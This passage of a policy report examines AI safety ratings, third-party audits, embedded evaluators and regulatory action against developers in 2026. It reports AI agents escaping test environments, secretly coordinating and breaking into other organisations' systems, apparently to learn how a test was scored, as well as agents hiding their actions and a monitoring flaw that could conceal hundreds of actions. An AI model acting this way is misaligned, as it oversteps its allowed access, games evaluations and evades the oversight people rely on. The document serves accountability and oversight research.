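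A shareholder proposal that cites a rating, or a fund that says it sold its shares because of a poor grade, would be good evidence that ratings matter to investors. The effect on the company might still be limited, as it was when MSCI's downgrades led funds to sell.

### Whether business customers explain high transparency scores

Business-focused developers did far better than the rest in the 2025 Transparency Index. Bommasani and colleagues report that on the upstream indicators, which cover areas such as training data and computing power, the four business-focused developers averaged about five times as many points as the other nine, which sell to consumers or to both. Business customers might be the reason for the gap. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model could face legal trouble over the model's training data, so it has good reason to ask where the data came from.

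The history of the scores does not fit this explanation well. AI21 Labs was already selling to businesses in 2023, when it scored 25. The index team then asked it to write a report, and in the next edition, seven months later, it scored 75 for the same model. Its customers' interest in transparency is unlikely to have grown that much in that time. Amazon, which sells its models mainly through its cloud business, scored only 12 in 2023.

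The 2025 average also leaves out business-focused companies that refused to take part. One of them gave its business model as the reason, which is the opposite of what the customer explanation predicts. Anthropic, which earns much of its revenue from businesses, got at most three of the 34 upstream points.

Willingness to write a report can't account for the whole gap either. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports and scored 41, 31 and 35 out of 100, while AI21 Labs scored 66 and IBM 95. To score that high, IBM must have disclosed many facts that few customers would request. It may have decided to be open and then found that this helped its sales. IBM and AI21 Labs also release open models, and with so few companies it is impossible to separate the effect of releasing open models from that of selling to businesses.

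The published scores allow a better test. If customers are making business-focused developers more open, those developers should lead by the most on subjects that affect customers' legal risk, such as copyright and data licences, and by much less on energy use or the pay of data workers. An equally large lead on every subject would suggest that these companies are more open for other reasons. Neither result would show that customers had looked at the index, because a customer can ask about training data without knowing that the index exists.

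Customers can also penalise a developer for being cautious. AFP reported that the Pentagon had banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety. Raters hope that poor grades will lead to lost contracts, but Anthropic had the best grade.

### Whether buyers, insurers and owners will ask questions

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that buyers, insurers and owners should put three questions to every developer:

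1. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for the decision to go ahead?
2. Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a power to stop the system and state whether anyone has used or tested that power.

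Rosenbacke and colleagues think that good answers would help a developer sell. A hospital has to justify its decisions to patients, and a bank to its regulator, so both can adopt AI only as quickly as they can defend what it does. The developer whose systems are easiest to defend should therefore win customers, and its rivals would have to match it. Investors could add pressure by publishing which companies had answered and voting their shares accordingly. They add that a trustee who ignored a publicly known risk could not later claim ignorance. That is true, but a trustee could often defend the investment by showing that they had considered the risk and accepted it.

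Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge some of their plan's weaknesses. If buyers don't ask, the first developer to answer pays for better governance and gains nothing, and only a law can then make the others follow. They also expect many answers to be fluent but impossible to check. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they could benefit if customers took their advice.

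A larger problem is that customers' interests are narrower than the public's. A hospital cares whether a model recommends the wrong dose, but it has much less reason to care what happens inside the developer's research network, where the Hugging Face attack began. OpenAI customers who asked only about their own risks would have missed that attack, because the victim was another company and they could have gone on using OpenAI's products without noticing anything wrong.

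Many customers also have little control over their own use of AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved AI agents running. They treat the figure as rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. But a firm that doesn't know which agents it is running is poorly placed to question their developers.

Insurers have a financial reason to assess AI risk because they pay when something goes wrong, but some have chosen to avoid the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and an insurer that excludes AI losses has no need to study a developer's grade. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures AI agents, but it tests them against its own standard. This makes sense because an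 insurer's losses depend on what a particular product does for a particular customer, and a grade for the whole developer is of little use in predicting that.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose an independent body that would judge developers' answers and publish the results every six months. Like other raters, it would have no power over a developer that ignored it. The same questions would have more force in a purchasing contract. A customer could refuse to sign until it had a proper answer, and might be able to claim damages or cancel if the answer turned out to be false. But it would first have to discover that the answer was false, and most customers have no access to a developer's internal records.

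## Auditors and the checking of what developers disclose

Customers can rarely look inside a developer to check its answers, but an auditor can if the developer or the law allows it. Raters have to trust most of what companies tell them, so audits could add an important check. But audits vary so much in who chooses the auditor, and in what the auditor may see and publish, that having been audited guarantees little by itself.

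### What an audit adds to a rating

In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, Midas could see that the documents for three releases contained no tiers, but not whether staff had assigned them privately. An audit could find that out in five steps.

1. **A standard.** The auditor starts from a written requirement, in this case OpenAI's promise to give each new model's risks a tier.
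2. **Access.** OpenAI hands over its internal risk assessments and the records of its release decisions, and lets the auditor talk to the staff who made them.
3. **Tests.** The auditor compares the dates of the assessments with the release dates, interviews staff separately, and repeats some evaluations to see whether the results support the tiers.
4. **A finding.** The auditor might report that staff had assigned tiers to two of the three models before release and had never assessed the other.
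5. **A duty to respond.** OpenAI has to correct the failure by a deadline or justify itself to someone with authority over it.

Raters already write standards and publish findings. An audit adds access to internal evidence, tests of that evidence and a duty to respond.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit schemes from fields such as finance, medicine and food. Ten used third-party auditors, and all ten gave them access to evidence that the public could not see. Nursing-home inspectors, for instance, can visit the home, read clinical records and interview people.

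In six of the ten, the audited organisation chose and paid its own auditor, and all six required auditors to be officially accredited. Only three of the ten required anyone to publish the audit's contents. A developer could therefore undergo a thorough audit without revealing anything more to anyone but the auditor.

Raji and colleagues also recommend narrow questions. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. A C for governance would therefore be too broad a starting point for an audit, but an auditor could reasonably start from a single indicator, such as whether a named person can stop a release.

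In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the most advanced AI developers. They want auditors to see models' inner workings, training processes, governance records and the company's allocation of computing power. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, because a model can cause harm before release.

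Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires more non-public evidence and covers risks across the company. At level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

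The levels matter because two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. If one auditor reads a company's summary of its monitoring alerts and another searches the original logs, both might report no serious incidents, but only the second could have found an incident that the monitors missed. Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

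Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. Two others work at SaferAI, and Rishi Bommasani of the Transparency Index also contributed, so several people who run ratings evidently agree that public information is not enough.

### OpenAI's C+ and the attack on Hugging Face

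The Future of Life Institute's July index, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, placed OpenAI first in risk assessment with a C+. The institute's staff attributed the lead to a broader set of evaluations and varied use of outside testers. Much of the evidence about outside testing comes from the companies. For example, in a survey response for an earlier edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and three private groups that had tested early versions of its o3 model.

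Days after the July index came out, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then allowed an investigation by two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

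METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The table compares what the index could have shown with what these two investigations found.

| Question | The index, from evidence to 3 June | The investigators, with access |
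|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI test its models for dangerous abilities? | Yes, more broadly than its rivals | Not their main question |
| What were its agents doing inside the company? | Only what OpenAI or others had disclosed | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Why did they attack? | The attack had not happened | Apparently to learn how a test's scoring worked |
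| Could agents evade OpenAI's monitoring? | Only what OpenAI or others had disclosed | Yes, a flaw could have hidden hundreds of actions |
| Did OpenAI fix the flaws? | The review had not happened | OpenAI said it had, but the reviewers did not verify this |

The agents were meant to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Nobody could have learned this from a model card. Access also changed the explanation of the agents' behavior. Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR later concluded that they seemed to be mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

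Better disclosure by OpenAI would probably not have helped the index, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into other systems for two months without anyone realising. This activity therefore probably began before the index's cut-off date, but an honest survey answer would have left it out. An auditor visiting OpenAI in May could also have missed it, unless the audit included the agents' own records.

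The index recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using its models internally before broad internal use, rather than afterwards. This recommendation was more useful than the grade. A board member or regulator who had followed it up in early July would have been asking about the right subject, although the recommendation did not predict the attack.

A more direct warning had come in May, when METR published its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their most capable internal models and non-public information for the report. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments and hiding what they had done. So the most relevant public evidence before the index's cut-off came from researchers who already had access.

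The index gave OpenAI credit for outside testing, but such testing can also go wrong. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Outside testing is still worth doing, but an indicator that counts outside testers provides little information about how safely they work.

The METR investigation also had serious limits. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the investigators to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and METR's chief scientist said these agents were often misled by the reasoning of the agents they were studying.

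The investigation was also not strictly an audit. The investigators were finding out what had happened, not checking OpenAI against a stated standard, and OpenAI had no duty to act on the findings. The investigators still wrote 91 pages about one week, while OpenAI's own report covered two months in 38 pages.

### Why these incidents cannot validate or discredit a rating

A C+ did not mean that nothing would go wrong. To learn whether grades predict incidents, researchers would need to compare how often incidents happen at companies with good and bad grades, and one attack at one company is not enough evidence.

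In a second case, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and had entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest faulty tests to April. Anthropic had the index's best overall grade. As at OpenAI, some of the conduct probably took place before the cut-off but was not yet public. By October METR was investigating these breaches as well.

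Meta also reported a smaller incident with rogue agents. The three companies that reported incidents ranked first, second and fourth of the nine in the index. Three companies picked at random from the nine would all be in the top four only about one time in 21. This does not show that a good grade makes an incident more likely.

A better explanation is that these companies run more capable agents, look harder for misbehaviour and disclose more of what they find. Raters give them credit for some of these habits. xAI or DeepSeek may have had similar incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

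A fair comparison would also need to account for how much each company uses its agents. A company that runs ten times as many agents as a rival and has five times as many incidents has half the rival's incident rate. To make that comparison, researchers would need compulsory reports based on one definition, figures for agent use, and several years of grades. Without them, the incidents are very weak evidence about which company is safest, though they are good evidence of what public information can miss.

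### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still hesitate to report bad news about a client. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to hire and pay their own auditors. At the others, the researchers made four changes:

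- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), when 59% actually did. They had recorded many readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was mainly their incentives.

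Plants whose auditors worked under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of several pollutants. That is a modest improvement for a typical plant, but the reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties. More honest reporting reduced pollution partly because the reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants.

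Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that audits are more accurate when the audited firm does not pay for them. That reading is fair, but the experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show that changing who pays would have been enough. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, because an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught.

Their review includes other, similar evidence. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to pick lenient ones. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services also tend to produce more favourable results. But regularly replacing auditors means each new one needs time to understand a complicated company.

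Anthropic's first choice of evaluator has several of these problems. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture helps its clients use Claude, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

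On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

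The letter also opposed any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this safeguard is too weak. Developers could still choose and pay evaluators directly, so even without such payments, an evaluator might lose its next contract for reporting bad results.

Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It has also discussed a role for METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

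Independent funding doesn't remove all of a developer's influence over an evaluator. METR needs access to unreleased models and internal records, and a developer can decline to invite it back. An evaluator could soften a report to protect its access even if the developer never pays it. A public body that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would address both problems.

The Future of Life Institute now asks about evaluators' financial ties in its company survey. This is sensible, because an index should not give a developer the same credit for a paid business partner as for an independent tester. But plants in Gujarat paid their auditors openly, and the reports were still badly wrong. Readers who know about a conflict can discount a report, but they still don't know what an independent auditor would have found. The Institute could give full credit only where someone other than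 the developer chose the evaluator and paid for the work.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The terms below come mostly from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Staff statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publication |
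| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Not announced | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not announced | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

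These projects are useful, and some of their terms are better than those of the summer review. In that review, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo, by contrast, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

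The agreements still give assessors far less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Raji and colleagues describe a study of factory monitoring in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews. If OpenAI chooses the people Apollo interviews, Apollo could miss problems for the same reason, even if no one lies to it.

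Three former OpenAI safety researchers said that the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well but may have a grievance, since it had recently dismissed them over how they shared information during an outside collaboration. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made similar criticisms. But the published limits on access support much of what these critics say.

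A more basic omission is that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei's proposal included this check, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Such a check would have settled the dispute about the missing risk tiers. METR's study of a training run might reveal something more dangerous than a missing tier, but it would not help a legislator or campaigner tell whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

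### Audit promises and audit laws

OpenAI says the four agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the accord in September and promised to use independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company can decide what counts as independent and how much the auditor may see. A company that hired a friendly auditor for a narrow review could plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

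Illinois' SB 315 concerns developers' duty to undergo audits. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help customers identify disreputable auditors, but it would not give developers a reason to hire good ones.

The original version of California's SB 813, introduced the same year, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with certified models would have received some protection in lawsuits, which would have given them a strong reason to seek certification. But if developers could choose their certifier, the most lenient might win the most business, as happened with car inspections. To prevent this, the state would need to assign certifiers, or at least repeat some of their tests and withdraw approval from certifiers whose results were wrong.

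Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit AI auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor had also earned consulting fees from the company and feared losing a lucrative client. The AI body could ban such consulting, set minimum terms for access, and stop developers from offering each evaluator different terms.

### Using ratings to choose what to audit

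There is no sign that the accord, the state measures or the two companies' arrangements use ratings to choose what to audit. OpenAI agreed a scope with each of its assessors. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run selected for it. Inspectors in other fields often choose targets by risk or complaint, and Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their later inspection results. Ratings of AI developers might also predict audit results, but nobody has tested this.

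Total scores would be a poor basis for choosing which company to audit. An auditor who started with the lowest-ranked company in July would have gone to Mistral and missed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Individual indicators are more promising. An auditor could prioritise claims that would matter most if they were false, claims on which raters disagree, and commitments that a developer has recently weakened. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, already lists confirming a company's internal assessments as one of the main purposes of third-party assessment.

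Some checks should be random. An audit body that can check 20 claims a year could take ten from the raters' list of doubtful claims and draw ten at random from everything else the developers have claimed. If five of the doubtful claims proved false and only one of the others did, the raters would seem to be good at spotting problems. But with so few checks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven, so the body would need several years of results. Random checks would also mean that even a highly rated developer could not rule out being checked.

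Raters could use the audit results to improve their ratings by marking each indicator as "claimed", "confirmed by an auditor" or "contradicted by an auditor". Customers could then see how much of a grade rested on the company's word. Auditors could supply these findings without publishing confidential evidence.

If auditors checked only published claims, developers could avoid scrutiny by publishing less, so audits should also cover subjects on which a developer has said nothing. Transparency indices are well suited to finding these subjects because they check every company for the same disclosures. If a developer refuses to say how it monitors its internal agents, a rater can give it a zero, but an auditor with access can examine the monitoring itself.

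## Regulators, courts and the power to impose consequences

An auditor can discover that a developer broke a promise, but only a public authority or a court can force the developer to answer and penalise it. Until recently, few authorities had powers written for AI developers. California's AI safety law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. Other American officials have used much older consumer laws. There is no sign that a rating prompted any of the resulting actions, although one action began with the kind of gap that a transparency index records.

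### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can send a developer a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

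The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some concerned model safety and outside evaluation, and the Commission did not name those recipients. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. This is the closest any regulator has come to acting on a transparency score, because failing to publish a document led directly to a request that companies had to answer. The Commission did not need a rater to identify these companies, since it could easily see which summaries were missing.

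The Commission's interest in OpenAI and Anthropic began differently, when both told it about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the AI Office sent them requests for information on the advice of its scientific panel, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. A Commission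 spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

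If the official is right, the Commission can ask about the test only after a model has escaped. Under the other argument, it could ask about a dangerous test that had not yet gone wrong.

Outsiders can bring a concern to the AI Office in two ways, neither of which requires the Commission to act. One is through the scientific panel, which consists of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Under the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the Commission can then use its powers to investigate. An alert has to give facts and reasons, so it could draw on a rater's documented finding but not on a letter grade. The other is a complaint tool for suspected breaches, which the Commission introduced alongside a separate tool for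 whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

### State disclosure laws

According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks, among other things, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

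The law follows a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. They think the state still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and work out how to sort the reports it gets.

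The concern about missing reports is well founded. California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company's computers without injuring anyone can therefore fall outside the definition.

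New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California has not announced any penalty under SB 53, despite the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI, so nobody yet knows how strictly a state will enforce such a law.

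### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers in almost any industry. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy, and plans to question senior executives. As of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

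The request for marketing materials shows how regulators can use consumer law to hold developers to what they voluntarily disclose. No federal law requires a developer to publish a safety policy, but if a developer advertises safeguards it does not have, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive.

State attorneys general have used similar laws over harm to chatbot users. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies about at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part. The recipients included Google, Meta and xAI (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Each state filed a separate case in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and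 Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

The states accuse OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. They want money and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Report. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. This demand goes well beyond the chatbot conversations that prompted the cases, and a judge may be reluctant to grant it.

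California's own lawsuit, which followed in November, shows how much more an investigator with a subpoena can learn than a rater can. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested this claim, but if it is true, a rater that read everything OpenAI published would have learned of at most about a third of the incidents.

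The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

The table summarises these actions as they stood in early December 2026.

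| Authority | Target | What prompted the action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | More than 30 AI companies | No published summary of training data | Requests sent in August |
| European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents' break-ins at other organisations | Replies under review, formal proceedings reportedly planned |
| FTC | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Not stated, though the subpoenas cover safety incidents | Investigation continuing |
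| Eight states | OpenAI | Alleged harm to ChatGPT users | Lawsuits filed in October |
| California | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Lawsuit filed in November |

Ratings might still help in cases about deception, which depend on comparing what a company told the public with what it did. Raters keep dated records of companies' claims, often with quotations. A prosecutor could use these to show what OpenAI was promising in a particular month, even if the company had since rewritten the web page. The grade itself would help little in court, because it is the rater's opinion.

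### How the laws affect the ratings

Law also influences what raters measure. The Future of Life Institute says the domains of its AI Safety Index echo principles in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a G7 reporting scheme. The index's information-sharing indicators include whether a developer participates in both, reports serious incidents and notifies governments.

A developer can earn credit in the ratings for obeying the law. The Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' leadership on safety. Customers may not care why a developer behaves well, but researchers need to know why to judge whether ratings improve behaviour. Raters could help by marking which indicators the law already requires each developer to meet. Once every developer has to report incidents, an indicator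 for having a reporting policy will no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Raters will then need a more demanding indicator, such as how long each developer took to notice its last incident.

The EU code probably does not explain why its signatories scored slightly higher in the 2025 Transparency Index, because it was finished too late. The pattern of scores is also evidence against that explanation. Wan and colleagues found that most of the difference between signatories and other companies came from downstream indicators, such as information about usage policies, but the Act only requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is upstream. With only 13 companies, a single outlier can also strongly affect the comparison, and IBM, a signatory, scored 95.

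The next edition could provide better evidence. The Act requires developers to publish a training-data summary whether or not they signed the code. If enforcement is working, both signatories and non-signatories should disclose more about training data after August 2026, and that increase should be larger than any increase in disclosure on subjects the Act doesn't cover, such as data workers' pay.

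### One incident under two systems

Suppose a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems during a test and nobody is hurt. The AI Safety Index's indicator on incident reporting is the part of any rating most relevant to this incident. Under voluntary disclosure, the five steps from a score to a consequence would be roughly as follows.

1. The Institute's panel judges how well the developer reports incidents. It can read documents and survey answers but cannot demand records. If the developer has not noticed the break-in, or has kept quiet about it, the panel will never learn of it.
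2. A reporter or legislator may notice a poor result. Nobody has to look, and the result is easy to miss because the panel combines ten indicators into one letter for information sharing.
3. The reporter asks the developer how many incidents it has had, and the developer can decline to answer. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complains that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents.
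4. The developer may invite outside investigators and set their terms, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. If it invites nobody, outsiders cannot verify its account.
5. Some customers may leave. An official can impose a penalty only if the developer has broken some other law, for instance by misleading consumers.

Now suppose that a law requires developers to report any break-in by their agents, including during tests. This is broader than SB 53.

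1. The developer must file a report by a deadline. Raters can still publish scores, but officials no longer depend on them to hear of the incident. The process stops here if the developer has not noticed the break-in or breaks the law by hiding it.
2. The report goes to an office whose job is to read it. It could still sit unread if hundreds arrive and the office has no good way to pick out the serious ones.
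3. An official sends questions with a deadline and can penalise a false answer. The developer can argue that the law does not apply, as lawyers have in Europe.
4. The official checks the answers by subpoenaing records or, in the EU, evaluating the model. This step can fail if the office lacks staff who can interpret the records.
5. The authority imposes a fine or sues, and the developer can appeal. Politics may also intervene, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

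The law helps most after a developer discovers an incident, because the developer can no longer end the matter by staying silent. It does much less to ensure that incidents are discovered. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day of discovery, which gives a careless developer a reason not to look. OpenAI's agents had reportedly been breaking into other systems for two months before anyone realised, and the deadline would not have started until then. Engadget reported that OpenAI itself has proposed requiring monitoring during training and testing, which would be a sensible remedy.

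A legal process can also be slow. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, although journalists had published many of the important facts within days.

### A workable arrangement

Ratings would be more useful if a specific finding reliably led to an official question. Most of what this requires already exists. The AI Office is best placed to connect these elements, because it can already demand answers, evaluate models and impose fines. The arrangement would have six parts.

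1. **Standard disclosures.** Developers publish the same short list of facts every six months. On incidents, for example, they state how many they found, how much agent activity they monitored and when they told the authorities. Raters use the same definitions.
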